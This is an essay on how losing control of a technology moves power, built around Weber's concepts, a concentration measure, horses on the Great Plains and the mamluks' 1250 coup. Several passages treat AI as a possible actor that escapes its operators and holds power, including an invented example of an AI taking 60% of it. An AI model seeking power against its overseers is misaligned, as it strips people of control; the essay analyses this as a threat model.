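# How losing control of a technology shifts power, from escaped horses to AI

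## What power and control mean, and how losing control moves power

Control of a technology has long been a source of power. States have dominated neighbours that lacked their weapons, and companies have grown rich on machines nobody else could build. Such power lasts only as long as the control does. The operator of a technology is the person or organisation that runs it and should be deciding what it does. An operator loses control when it can no longer decide who uses the technology or what the technology does. This happens when thieves take designs, rivals copy them, machines break down, or an instrument acts on its own, as soldiers and animals always could and certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems now can.

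When people lose control of a technology, somebody usually gains power and somebody loses it. Power may concentrate, meaning that fewer actors hold it or the strongest hold a larger share, or it may fragment, meaning that more actors hold it or their shares become more even. Losing control often spreads power, since more people have a secret once it gets out. But a frightened government may respond to a leak by tightly restricting the technology, and a technology that nobody controls may take power away from everyone at once. Telling these outcomes apart requires distinguishing "power" from "control", two words that people use almost interchangeably.

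### Power

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Power in this sense comes in degrees, exists only in relation to other people, and can rest on anything from money to weapons. Weber found this concept too broad for much of his work, so he also defined a narrower one, *Herrschaft*, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. In one of his examples, a big bank is strong enough to force other banks into a cartel. Weber would call this power, but not *Herrschaft* unless the bank also issues orders that the others obey as orders.

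Much of the power that technology gives is like a bank's. Its holder doesn't have to command anyone; others give way because they want what the machine makes or fear what it can do. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's wording for the study of AI. Their version, which is more useful here, defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, including against the resistance of others. An actor can be a person, a company or a state, and could be a machine if the machine had aims of its own.

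### Control

Writers on AI have worried about "loss of control" for years, mostly without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The outcome must also depend on what the actor does, so nobody controls the sunrise. The definition doesn't require mastery over some other thing, and such mastery doesn't guarantee control. A farmer who manages his field well but cannot cook will go hungry even after an excellent harvest.

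Chin and colleagues named four requirements. The actor must be able to set goals, and to drop or replace them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament can't do this, even though it still exists and may recover.

The actor also needs a means of reaching its goals that includes a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. A failure at any step can be enough to cause a loss of control. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, and the false readings eventually led to the crash.

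A sound control loop is no use without enough capacity to meet whatever disturbs it. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby named this condition the law of requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. A very strong heater may also fail if its thermostat takes only one reading a year. Chin and colleagues therefore separated what a system can do from what it will do in practice. For example, an army may have enough guns and still lose because it cannot move them to where the enemy is.

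Finally, the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole. A delivery company wants parcels to arrive on time, but its drivers have their own goals, and the company doesn't drive the vans itself. It sets routes and pays bonuses so that drivers, pursuing their own interests, mostly deliver the parcels. Giving drivers more discretion lets them deal with more surprises, but also lets them do more things the company doesn't want. Any operator whose instrument makes decisions faces the same trade-off.

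### How power and control come apart

Chin and colleagues give the example of Ayrton Senna, whose steering column fractured at the 1994 San Marino Grand Prix. He was driving one of the fastest cars in the world but could not steer it. The owner of a weapon, an army or an AI system can be in the same position. The capacity still exists and may still legally belong to the owner, but the owner no longer decides the results.

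In Weber's sense, that owner loses power, though perhaps not immediately. Power can rest on what other people believe, so rivals who don't know the steering has failed will keep giving way. People can also have control without power, as when someone uses a thermostat to control the temperature of a room but has no power over anyone.

Chin and colleagues emphasize that control also always belongs to a particular actor and applies at a particular level. The delivery company cannot decide how a driver takes a corner, but it decides which towns get parcels. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. An operator can therefore lose control of a detail while keeping control of everything it cares about, or control every detail and still lose control of the larger goal.

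*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) uses two stories to show that people with different relations to the same machine may also fare differently. One, from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, is about a designer whose creation learns to outplay him. The other, by the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity, is about Jessica, a teenager who has neither the money nor the knowledge to protect her hand-me-down laptop. Intruders take control of it from her and record her through its camera and microphone.

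### Whom the technology obeys afterwards

Chin and colleagues sort failures by which of the four requirements fails, which is a good way to find the fault. For tracing power, it is more useful to ask who controls the technology after the operator loses control.

Somebody else may gain control of a technology through theft, copying, a leak or a gift that the giver cannot take back. The technology itself may still work perfectly. How much the original owner loses depends largely on whether the thing taken is an object or information. The owner of a stolen ship can no longer use it, but the owner of a copied design can still build from it and has lost only exclusive control, the ability to keep a working technology out of other people's hands. That can still be a very large loss, because a state that could dictate terms when it had the only cannon in the region has to bargain once other states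 there have cannon too.

A machine may malfunction so that nobody controls it. The operator loses the use of it and may have to pay for the damage. Since nobody else has gained a working machine, the direct gains go to competitors, who become stronger relative to the operator without doing anything.

A technology that escapes control may also act for itself. Chin and colleagues would count an AI system as an actor if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and they set aside whether it is conscious. Unlike a stolen or broken tool, such a system can hold power itself. Wiener explained how a machine could outdo its maker, and Elkus sets out Wiener's conditions: all the legal moves in a game must be knowable, a clear standard must rank moves as better or worse, and the player must be able to adjust its moves to score higher. A program that meets these conditions can learn to beat its designer,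 even though all its abilities originally came from the designer. The argument is solid for board games, but it applies to the wider world only to the extent that the world resembles a game with a known score. People who accept Wiener's reasoning can therefore still disagree about how much to fear such machines.

There is no sharp line between an instrument that malfunctions and one that acts for itself. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a novice enchants a broom to do his chores, finds that he cannot stop it, chops it in half and then has two brooms at work. One could call the broom defective or say that it has a goal. A practical test is whether the machine adapts when its operator tries to intervene. A machine pursuing a goal may work around the intervention, while one that has merely broken will not. This is why Wiener thought an adversary that adapts is more dangerous than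 one that lashes out at random.

### Direct effects and reactions

Power moves directly when the technology changes hands, stops working or starts pursuing its own ends. It also moves indirectly, through how other people react. Governments may ban the technology, license it or take it over. Rivals may arm themselves or speed up their own projects, and the public may refuse to buy from the company that had the accident. These reactions can give power to actors who never controlled the technology, such as a licensing authority.

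Stead and Hobbs list both hacking and seizing control by policy, force or coercion among the ways someone could suddenly acquire power through AI. A hack moves power directly, but it could also help a government take control by policy. The government needs a justification for doing so, and somebody else's hack would supply one.

Power can shift even if nobody has lost control of the technology. People take precautions against thefts and accidents that they only imagine, and these require guards, inspectors and someone in charge of them. This creates new authority whether or not the threat is real. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that nuclear power favours authoritarian arrangements partly because it needs such precautions. These cases are hard to use as evidence because if nobody ever steals nuclear material, the guards may have prevented a theft, or there may never have been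 a thief.

The direct effect of losing control and the reaction to it can also shift power in opposite directions. Copying lets more people use a technology, but the response may leave fewer people with the legal right to use it. The overall result depends partly on how long each effect lasts. Information that has spread is very hard to retract. A legislature can repeal an emergency rule, at least in principle, though the agency that enforces it has reasons to keep it.

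### Competition that nobody steers

Rivals' reactions can add up to a result that none of them wanted. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this argument in a paper on technological determinism, the family of views that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. He later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and restated the argument in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

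Dafoe was responding to a split among scholars. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology as a force with its own direction, which people did not control. The constructivists who came after them studied particular inventions closely and found no such force, only people making decisions based on their interests and ideas. Dafoe thinks each side was right about the scale it studied, because people in any workshop or ministry make choices, and over centuries competition determines which of those choices survive.

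When a new technology appears, every group is free to ignore it until one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The others must then adopt it too, or lose resources and perhaps territory to that group. An old reply to technological determinism was that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe accepts the image and adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." This can work even if wars are rare, because people foresee them. Dafoe compares the process to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers discard a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane. States likewise abandon ways of living that they expect would make them lose.

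Japan is Dafoe's main case. By his account, the Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled for some two and a half centuries, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. In 1853 the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and announced that he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques. The argument holds even if some guns remained, as long as Japan chose a path that left it weaker than foreign powers and stayed on it until one of them used that advantage.

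Dafoe's other example is less violent. According to the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until a world war made the extra cost unaffordable.

Dafoe says that few cases are as clear-cut as Japan's. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan for a long time, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to fall behind. Wiblin also doubted that present-day Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, adopts technologies for fear of invasion. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined, but maintained that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still sway governments. The evidence suggests that the pressure to adopt a technology is strong where rivals are close and the advantage is large, and weak elsewhere, but it does not show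 that any particular technology had to win.

Even in this moderate form, the argument matters because it describes a situation that theft, malfunction and disobedient machines do not cover. Every shipyard builds the ships its government ordered, and every ship goes where it is steered. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, each actor is in control at the level of its own machines, but none is at the level of the whole. The idea of gradual disempowerment, in which AI erodes human influence step by step, is similar.

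### Counting the holders of power

Whether power has become more concentrated is partly a matter of arithmetic. Political scientists have a convenient measure in the effective number of parties, which Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera devised in the late 1970s to describe how fragmented a parliament is. Applied to power in general, it becomes the effective number of holders. Give each holder a share of the total, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the sum:

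N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring gives large holders more weight. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure concentration. In the example on Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* page, an effective number of 4.14 means the system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 parties of equal size.

In an example with invented numbers, four holders of a technology have 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the power that comes from it. The squares of their shares add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34, so the effective number is 1/0.34, or about 2.94. The table shows how several kinds of lost control would change that number.

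| Event | Shares afterwards (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting position) | 50, 20, 20, 10 | 2.94 |
| The technology leaks and all four end up equal | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.00 |
| The leader's machine fails and the others absorb its share in proportion | 40, 40, 20 | 2.78 |
| A government reacts by licensing a single holder | 100 | 1.00 |
| An AI takes 60% and the four keep their old proportions | 60, 20, 8, 8, 4 | 2.41 |

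The leak has the expected effect. More surprisingly, the leader's failure leaves power slightly more concentrated than before, because the drop from four holders to three outweighs the more equal shares among those that remain. The largest share still drops from 50% to 40%, so someone who cares mainly about domination by one actor would call the change an improvement.

An alternative count makes the disagreement clearer. In *The Effective Number of Relevant Parties*, Caulier and Dumont (2005) objected that the usual measure still shows several players when one party has more than half the seats and can ignore the rest. They kept the formula but replaced seat shares with voting power, which depends on how often a party's departure would leave a coalition without a majority. On the invented numbers, their method gives 1.92 for the starting position, because no majority is possible without the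 leader. After the leader's failure it gives 3, because any two of the three remaining parties can outvote the third. By this count, the leader's fall has fragmented power. Voting power is the better measure when actors get their way by forming coalitions, and plain shares are better when each acts alone with what it has, as sellers in a market do.

The AI example exposes a worse problem. The effective number falls only from 2.94 to 2.41, even though the four human holders together have gone from all of the power to 40% of it. Caulier and Dumont's method gives exactly 1 here, which shows that one holder dominates, but neither figure shows that this holder is not human. The humans' shares relative to one another have not changed, so the effective number calculated for them alone is still 2.94. Any use of the measure where a machine may hold power therefore has to report the total human share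 separately.

A more basic limit is that power in Weber's sense is a probability within a relationship, so nobody can measure it directly and divide it into percentages. Analysts have to count something else, such as troops, sales or computing capacity, and argue that it stands in for power. Very different distributions can also produce the same effective number. Trinity College Dublin notes that a value of 3.00 can describe a parliament of three parties or one of twenty-three. The effective number is best for comparing the same actors before and after an event, shown alongside their individual shares.

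### Four questions for every case

Anyone comparing a herd of escaped horses with a leaked AI model needs to ask the same things about both:

1. Who held the technology before? Without a starting position there is no telling whether a later one is more concentrated.
2. What kind of control did the operator lose? The technology may have come to obey others, broken down or begun to act for itself, and in some cases people only feared that it would.
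3. Who gained power and who lost it, directly or through the reactions of governments, rivals and the public?
4. How long did the change last? Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for concentrations of power that have become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse them. A company that loses its lead for a week and a people that loses its land for good may look alike on the first day.

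## Spanish horses on the Great Plains

War horses are a source of power, as cannons and ships are, but they can also breed, move and feed themselves. Horses evolved in the Americas but died out there thousands of years before the conquistador Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with 16 of them in 1519. According to a news feature in Science (2023), the shock they gave local people helped him defeat the Aztec Empire within two years. Spain's northernmost colony, New Mexico, later owed much of its strength to having horses when its neighbours had none, but by the 1770s Comanches on horseback had nearly destroyed it.

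### A monopoly that needed herders

Spanish settlers founded New Mexico in 1598, on the edge of the Great Plains, the grasslands east of the Rocky Mountains. The settlers were very few. *The Spread of Spanish Horses in the Southwest* (Worcester, 1944) collects Spanish documents, including one in which a friar put the population of the capital, Santa Fe, at about 1,000 in 1630, including 700 Native people in the settlers' service. He also praised the colony's horses as excellent for war. A small garrison that could ride had a great advantage over larger numbers of people on foot.

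To keep this advantage, Spanish custom forbade Native people to ride. But ranchers needed mounted herders, and most available workers were Native, so officials kept making exceptions. A 1601 order, in a collection of labour ordinances from Mexico's national university, UNAM (2019), let one rancher's Native foremen use saddle and bridle while they were with his herds. A 1605 licence, in UNAM's *Transportes*, allowed ox-carters two mounted Native workers each to round up their oxen. In 1621 New Mexico's leading settlers got permission to employ Native herders too. These men learned to handle horses, and some converts later ran away to join independent tribes.

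A horse falls somewhere between an object and information. Stealing one deprives the owner of it, as stealing a ship does. But anyone with a mare and a stallion can breed more, somewhat as anyone with a leaked AI model can copy it. In 1609, a friar recommended that the Church reward converts with livestock, including mares.

Governors were still trying to control what left the colony in the eighteenth century. In 1708 Chacon Medina Salazar y Villarenor, in a *Bando*, or public proclamation, forbade soldiers to sell or barter animals from the colony's herd. The archive catalogue in the University of Arizona's *Commerce (Regulation)* lists a 1735 ban on selling arms to non-Christian Native people and a 1737 ban on all trade with them. That same year the governor refused a request from the citizens of Albuquerque to sell grain and livestock outside the colony.

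A 1754 ban covered mares, stallions, mules, donkeys and weapons. It did not mention geldings, and the governor set the price of a horse at 12 to 15 skins, so he was apparently willing to sell horses as long as the buyers could not breed them. The ban came far too late to prevent such breeding.

### The Pueblo Revolt and the earlier leak

Historians long dated the loss of control to 1680, when the Pueblo peoples, town-dwelling farmers under Spanish rule, revolted and drove the colonists out of New Mexico for more than a decade. They seized most of the horses, which spread to neighbouring nations through trade and raids. The historian Pekka Hämäläinen wrote in *Horse*, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln encyclopedia entry, that horses had entered the Plains soon after 1598 but spread widely only after the revolt, reaching the Missouri River in the 1730s and the Canadian Prairies in the 1770s.

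This chronology relied heavily on European written records, and Europeans couldn't record horses in places they had not visited. Two members of the team that challenged the chronology made this point in *Archaeology and genomics together with Indigenous knowledge revise the human-horse story*, an article in The Conversation. Much of the Plains and the Rockies had no European observers until the eighteenth or nineteenth century.

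Taylor, Librado and colleagues studied horse bones in *Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies* (2023). Three of the 33 specimens clearly predated the revolt, Nature Asia reported. The number is small partly because radiocarbon dating cannot easily distinguish a horse that died in the 1670s from one that died in 1900.

One of the three was a foal from Blacks Fork in south-western Wyoming, hundreds of kilometres north of the nearest Spanish outpost. It died at about six months old, sometime between 1600 and 1650. Growths on its skull suggest that someone tethered it, and its face had healed after a kick from another horse. People buried it with three coyote skulls, probably in a ceremony. Chemical analysis indicated that the foal was born nearby, so somebody in Wyoming already had mares.

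The second was a nine-year-old horse from the Kaw River in Kansas, dated to before 1650. Its teeth contained chemical traces of maize, a crop that Plains people relied on in winter, and of water from farther north, perhaps Iowa. Damage to the teeth and skull suggests that someone rode it. Vore Buffalo Jump's *Native American Horses* (2026) adds that the rider probably used a Spanish-style curb bit, a metal mouthpiece that works as a lever. The remaining bones came from Paa'ko, a Pueblo village near Albuquerque, and may be older than the colony.

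DNA from the wider collection showed mainly Spanish ancestry and no direct descent from America's ice-age horses. Taylor and colleagues concluded that horses had reached the central Plains and the northern Rockies by the first half of the 1600s, probably through Native trade networks.

They also used a statistical model to estimate that Native people in the West first adopted horses between 1516 and 1599. This estimate is much less certain. The historian Ted Binnema told Science that Native people having horses before 1680 fitted what historians had been writing for decades, but that Spanish troops who entered New Mexico in 1598 had mentioned no mounted warriors. Evidence of riders before 1598 would be a big discovery, he said, and "this isn't enough to convince me."

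Even without the model, the bones show that the Spanish had begun losing control of their horses well before the revolt. Worcester had already found signs of this in the documents. Apaches were raiding Spanish herds by 1608 and were probably riding by the 1620s. Around 1650, Christian converts handed over Spanish horses for a planned uprising, and in 1672 a friar described the province as totally sacked. However, three early specimens are too few to show how many horses had escaped, and the revolt may still have released more than all the earlier thefts and trades combined.

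### Many nations on horseback

Every stolen horse eroded the Spanish advantage by giving an enemy a mount and taking one from a colonist. According to a 1680s account of Nueva Vizcaya, another northern province, raids forced the inhabitants to go on foot, which left them able to offer little resistance. The colonists returned to New Mexico in the 1690s but never regained exclusive control of horses.

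Power fragmented as nation after nation learned to ride. In 1690 the French explorer Henri de Tonty found four or five horses at every cabin in a Hasinai village in eastern Texas. Some of the horses carried Spanish brands, and he bought four for seven hatchets and a string of glass beads. The Apaches gained the most at first. A missionary wrote in 1689 that they fought on armoured horses and in the end conquered all the tribes.

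Horses reached some peoples before others, so those who still walked were suddenly weaker than neighbours who rode. On the northern Plains, mounted Shoshones pushed into the hunting grounds of the Blackfeet, who were so unfamiliar with horses that they compared them to stags without horns.

### How the Comanches came to dominate

The Comanches began as a small group of Shoshones who hunted bison on foot and used dogs to carry their possessions. *The Kinetic Empires of Native American Nomads* (Hämäläinen, 2021) describes how they moved south, allied with the Utes, and acquired enough horses by the early eighteenth century to raid New Mexico. They then invaded the southern Plains, where the Apaches also had horses but often combined hunting with irrigated farming. Both peoples needed the same few river valleys, the Apaches for fields and the Comanches for winter grass and shelter. By 1763 the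 Comanches had expelled most of the Apaches and held about 250,000 square miles.

Climate helped the Comanches turn this territory into lasting power. The Spanish horses came from North African desert stock and thrived on the dry southern grasslands, while the long winters farther north killed many animals every year. Northern nations therefore had to keep buying or stealing replacements. The Comanches, whose herds eventually reached some 150,000 animals, traded them horses for guns, powder, iron and corn. These customers had reason to stay on good terms with the Comanches, who therefore lost few horses to raiders.

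They took many of these horses from Spanish ranches, usually leaving enough animals so the owners could breed more. They attacked one settlement and traded with the next, sometimes selling stolen goods to other colonists. The National Park Service's *A Forgotten Kingdom* describes the Spanish as "paying twice for their own items."

Spain eventually changed its approach and made treaties with the Comanches, in Texas in 1785 and in New Mexico in 1786. Officials hoped that gifts and trade would make the Comanches dependent and turn them into loyal subjects. New Mexico opened its settlements to Comanche traders, and guns and horses now moved freely to the people governors had tried to keep them from. The peace in New Mexico lasted until Spanish rule ended in 1821. In Texas it depended on gifts, and the raids resumed when money ran short after 1800. Hämäläinen calls the gifts tribute, which is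 fair for Texas, where officials were paying to avoid attack.

After 1821 Mexico tried to end the payments, and Comanche war parties responded by raiding as far as a thousand miles south of the centre of their territory. Mexican officials in Texas and New Mexico then resumed the payments, which mostly diverted the raids to other parts of Mexico.

### An empire without a government

Hämäläinen argues that the Comanches built a "kinetic empire", one based on movement. They had a core territory, took tribute and captives from a wide area around it, and absorbed thousands of outsiders. They wanted access to horses, grass and markets, and had little interest in governing foreign towns.

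The Comanches never had a central government, which is the obvious objection to calling them an empire. In the mid-eighteenth century they may have had 200 bands, each with its own leader and council. Three larger divisions later elected head chiefs and sometimes met to decide on treaties and general war, but bands still organised small raids themselves. Hämäläinen concedes that the confederacy had "no fixed center or bureaucracy". Other scholars call such nomadic powers "shadow" or "quasi" empires, partly because they depended on the settled states they exploited. Hämäläinen thinks these labels treat the settled state as the only real model and describe nomads by what they lack.

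Weber distinguished power from command. The Comanches had power over New Spain because they could get horses and tribute from it against its will, but they rarely gave it orders. Whether they acted as one power matters more than whether they were an empire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they held 60% of the power on the southern Plains and four rivals held 10% each. The effective number of holders is 2.5 if the Comanches count as one, but 6.25 if their three divisions count separately with 20% each. Counting them as one makes sense for treaties and general war, but not for an ordinary horse raid, which a band could launch without asking anybody.

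### What horses cost their new owners

Horses also changed who held power inside each nation. A Comanche or Kiowa family of average wealth might own ten or twenty horses, while a few men owned hundreds and controlled much of the trade. Men without horses had to borrow them for hunting and work as herders in return. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's entry describes fairly equal societies turning into early class societies, and suggests that women may have lost status as mounted men took over the bison hunt. By the 1830s the Comanches held about 2,000 captives as slaves, mostly women and children, who tended horses and prepared hides.

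On the northern Plains, a scarcity of horses worsened inequality and war. Rich Blackfeet lent horses to poor hunters and took at least half of the bison robes as payment. Nations that lost horses in winter replaced them by raiding their neighbours, who then raided others. These wars lasted more than half a century and killed so many men that, by one estimate, women made up 65 to 75% of many northern societies.

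On the southern Plains, horses competed with bison for grass and water in the river valleys, while hunters killed more bison for the hide trade. Bison numbers were falling by the 1830s, long before a severe drought began in the late 1840s. The Comanches had built their power on both animals, but there was not enough grass for such large herds of each.

### Guns, disease and trade

Horses alone do not explain which peoples gained power on the Plains. The Apaches rode horses before the Comanches did but still lost the southern Plains to them. The Comanches suffered heavy losses in the mid-eighteenth century against enemies with better weapons, and became secure only after they acquired guns through trade. In the north, the Blackfeet obtained guns through Native middlemen, and by the 1770s the mounted Shoshones were in full retreat.

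Disease could matter even more. The Lakotas, who later dominated the northern Plains, at first could not break into the Missouri Valley, where farming peoples lived in fortified villages. Smallpox then killed up to two thirds of the villagers between 1775 and 1782, while the scattered Lakotas suffered less and moved in. They had horses by then but had used them only for transport during their advance to the river. The case for the horse's importance is stronger on the southern Plains, where people raided on horseback and horses were the main good they traded, though the Comanches also benefited from living far from the trade routes along which epidemics spread.

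Comanche dominance lasted about a century. Drought and disease broke it around 1850, soon after the United States defeated Mexico, which Comanche raids had already weakened. The Comanches recovered briefly after the American Civil War and began raiding across Texas again. The US Army responded by burning their winter camps and killing their horses, while professional hunters destroyed the remaining bison. By 1875 nearly all the surviving Comanches, about 1,700 people, were on a reservation.

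## The slave soldiers who took over Egypt in 1250

Unlike a stolen horse, which worked for whoever rode it, the soldiers who killed the sultan of Egypt in 1250 acted for themselves. They were mamluks, men whom rulers had bought as young slaves and trained for war. Mamluks were people with their own ambitions and grievances, not machines. But rulers had designed military slavery to produce an armed force obedient to one man, and in Egypt that force took power for itself, as people fear AI might.

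### Making soldiers loyal to one master

Muslim rulers imported enslaved boys and young men from non-Muslim lands to avoid depending on local lords for troops. Many of those in thirteenth-century Egypt were Kipchak Turks from the steppe. They arrived without relatives or allies, converted to Islam and trained for years. They owed their training, and usually their eventual freedom, to the man who had bought them. The most successful also owed him their rank as emirs, or commanders, and their right to collect revenue from a piece of land.

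*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) draws on the work of the historian Patricia Crone, who argued that cutting the slave soldier off from everyone else made him "a superb instrument of his master's will". This isolation also made any loss of obedience more disastrous, because nothing else tied him to the state.

Other members of a ruling family could see the danger in such purchases. In 1230 al-Salih Ayyub, a prince of the Ayyubid dynasty, was governing Egypt while his father, Sultan al-Kamil, was in Syria. The prince bought a large number of mamluks, 1,000 according to one chronicle and 400 according to another (Lev, 2023, *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah and the Political Legacy of Sultan al-Ṣāliḥ*). The mother of al-Salih's half-brother wrote to the sultan that al-Salih meant to seize the country. Al-Kamil arrested several of his son's men, tried to recover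 the money, and exiled al-Salih beyond the Euphrates.

Mamluks were not always loyal, even while their master lived. When al-Salih later lost Damascus to his uncle, his army of 5,000 to 6,000 men fell apart, and some of his own mamluks deserted him. He spent seven months in prison with a few companions, including Shajar al-Durr, an enslaved woman who later became his wife, and a mamluk named Baybars. Then a coup removed his half-brother from the Egyptian throne, and al-Salih became sultan in 1240. He created a new mamluk regiment, the Bahriyya, and built it a base on an island in the Nile.

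### A death during a crusade

In June 1249 a crusading army under Louis IX of France landed at Damietta, on the Egyptian coast. Al-Salih was so ill that his men had to carry him to the front on a litter. He died on 23 November, with the crusaders still advancing.

The sultan's heir was his only living son, Turanshah, whom he apparently despised. According to El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, the sultan told his deputy in Cairo, Husam al-Din, to keep the throne empty and let the caliph in Baghdad choose a successor. When Husam al-Din suggested sending for Turanshah, the sultan shouted that he would bring his son to Cairo only to kill him. Much of this comes from Husam al-Din, through a historian who was his close friend. Husam al-Din later served the men who overthrew Turanshah, so he had a reason to emphasize the sultan's doubts about his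 son.

The sultan's inner circle, including Shajar al-Durr and the eunuch in charge of the mamluks, kept his death secret and sent for Turanshah anyway. Turanshah reached the army in February 1250. By April the Egyptians had defeated the crusaders and captured Louis. On 3 May al-Salih's mamluks murdered their new sultan. Johnston's *The Mamluk Revolution, 1250* retells the French chronicler Jean de Joinville's account, in which the killers burst in at the end of a feast, Turanshah fled to a tower, and they set it on fire.

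Shajar al-Durr then ruled for about three months, with a mamluk emir named Aybak commanding the army. The caliph and the Ayyubid princes of Syria refused to accept her, so she had to marry Aybak, who took the title of sultan. He shared the title for a while with a six-year-old Ayyubid boy, whom the new regime later imprisoned. The Mamluk Sultanate lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

Al-Salih's mamluks had felt loyal to him, but that loyalty did not pass to his son Turanshah with the throne. Turanshah had not bought or promoted them, and he had been far away while they trained. They also had reason to fear him, because a new sultan normally wanted his own men in the best posts and had to remove others to make room. Al-Kamil had removed a group of disloyal emirs around 1221 and given their revenues to his own mamluks. Once al-Salih was dead, his soldiers had few other ties that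 might have kept them loyal to the dynasty, because the system had worked by removing such ties.

Lev doubts that the Bahriyya deserves its fame. He describes it as a small corps that lacked cohesion and eventually dispersed, and asks how historians came to see it as central to the change of regime. If he is right, some officers and their allies carried out the coup, not the mamluks as a body. Al-Salih's method of control failed whether or not Lev is right, but the weaker the regiment was, the more the outcome depended on Turanshah's isolation and wartime confusion.

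### The guardianship dilemma

The sultan faced what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. The philosopher David Hume made a related point in 1741, writing that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his mamluks "like men, by their opinion".

An example with invented numbers shows what a ruler can do about it. Suppose a soldier gains 100 if a revolt succeeds, loses 50 if it fails, and receives 20 for staying loyal. If p is the chance of success, revolt pays when

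100p − 50(1 − p) > 20

which works out to p > 70/150, or about 47%. Doubling the pay to 40 raises the threshold to 90/150, or 60%. Harsher punishment also raises it. If failure costs 100 and pay stays at 20, the soldier needs a 60% chance too.

The soldier must also believe that the pay will continue. In 1220, while he was fighting an earlier crusade, al-Kamil discovered a conspiracy among his emirs. He gave them money and larger revenue grants. A year later, after the crusaders had left, he exiled the conspirators and took the grants back. Anyone who remembered this would have had less faith that a frightened sultan's gifts would last.

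### When soldiers intervene

In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) asks why armies intervene in politics in some countries and obey civilians in others. Dictators usually leave everyday repression to the police, but only the army can defeat a large, organised and violent opposition. An army that knows this can demand money, privileges and a say in policy, and can threaten the ruler with the same resources it uses against the opposition.

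Svolik's shorter essay, *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012), describes how a ruler's relationship with the army changes as he needs it more. A ruler who barely needs soldiers can keep them weak. Tunisia's presidents did so for decades, accepting the risk that a mass uprising might overwhelm their police, as one did in 2011. A ruler who needs the army somewhat more has to bargain with it. The soldiers threaten a coup to win concessions, the ruler defies them to test whether they mean it, and sometimes one side goes too far. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif was popular when he forced out one army chief in 1998. He had lost that popularity by 1999, when he tried to dismiss the next chief and the army deposed him.

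A ruler who cannot survive without the army gives it whatever it wants. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and it complied because it expected a coup if it refused. The next president did as the army wished.

Svolik's model therefore implies that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses is intermediate, and his data on many countries support this. At the highest levels of threat, the ruler avoids a coup and keeps his title. But soldiers decide what the government does, so power, in the sense of getting the outcomes one wants, has already moved to them.

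### Why a dangerous enemy can keep soldiers loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers who seize power during a grave threat must still defeat the enemy or lose everything they have just won. They think the usual reasoning overlooks this when it concludes that a grave threat makes a coup more likely by forcing the ruler to build a strong army.

Suppose the invented soldier's country now faces an enemy with an even chance of conquering it, whoever rules, and conquest would leave him with nothing. His pay of 20 is then worth 10 on average, and the prize of 100 is worth 50. He still loses 50 immediately if a revolt fails. Revolt is now worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%, so the threat of conquest deters him as much as doubling his pay would.

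McMahon and Slantchev's own model has a ruler who chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. Let A be the strength of the general's army, T the strength of the outside enemy, and 1 the strength of the ruler's own guards. The general wins a coup with probability A/(A + 1) and defeats the enemy with probability A/(A + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

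T ≥ (A/c) × [A/(A + 1) − b − c]

With b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, a general as strong as the guards never revolts. A general four times as strong as the guards stays loyal only if the enemy is at least 3.3 times as strong as the guards. For a general nine times as strong, that threshold rises to 10.5.

A ruler who knows T can use this to avoid coups altogether. She picks the most capable general she can find, preferably from a group that already does well under her rule, and limits his resources if the enemy is too weak to keep him loyal. This may leave the country with a weaker defence than it needs.

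The ruler faces a dilemma when the general knows the size of the threat and she does not. If she assumes it is small, she keeps the army weak, and a strong enemy may defeat it. If she assumes it is large, she builds a strong army, which will attempt a coup if the threat turns out to be small. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat causes coups, rather than the threat itself.

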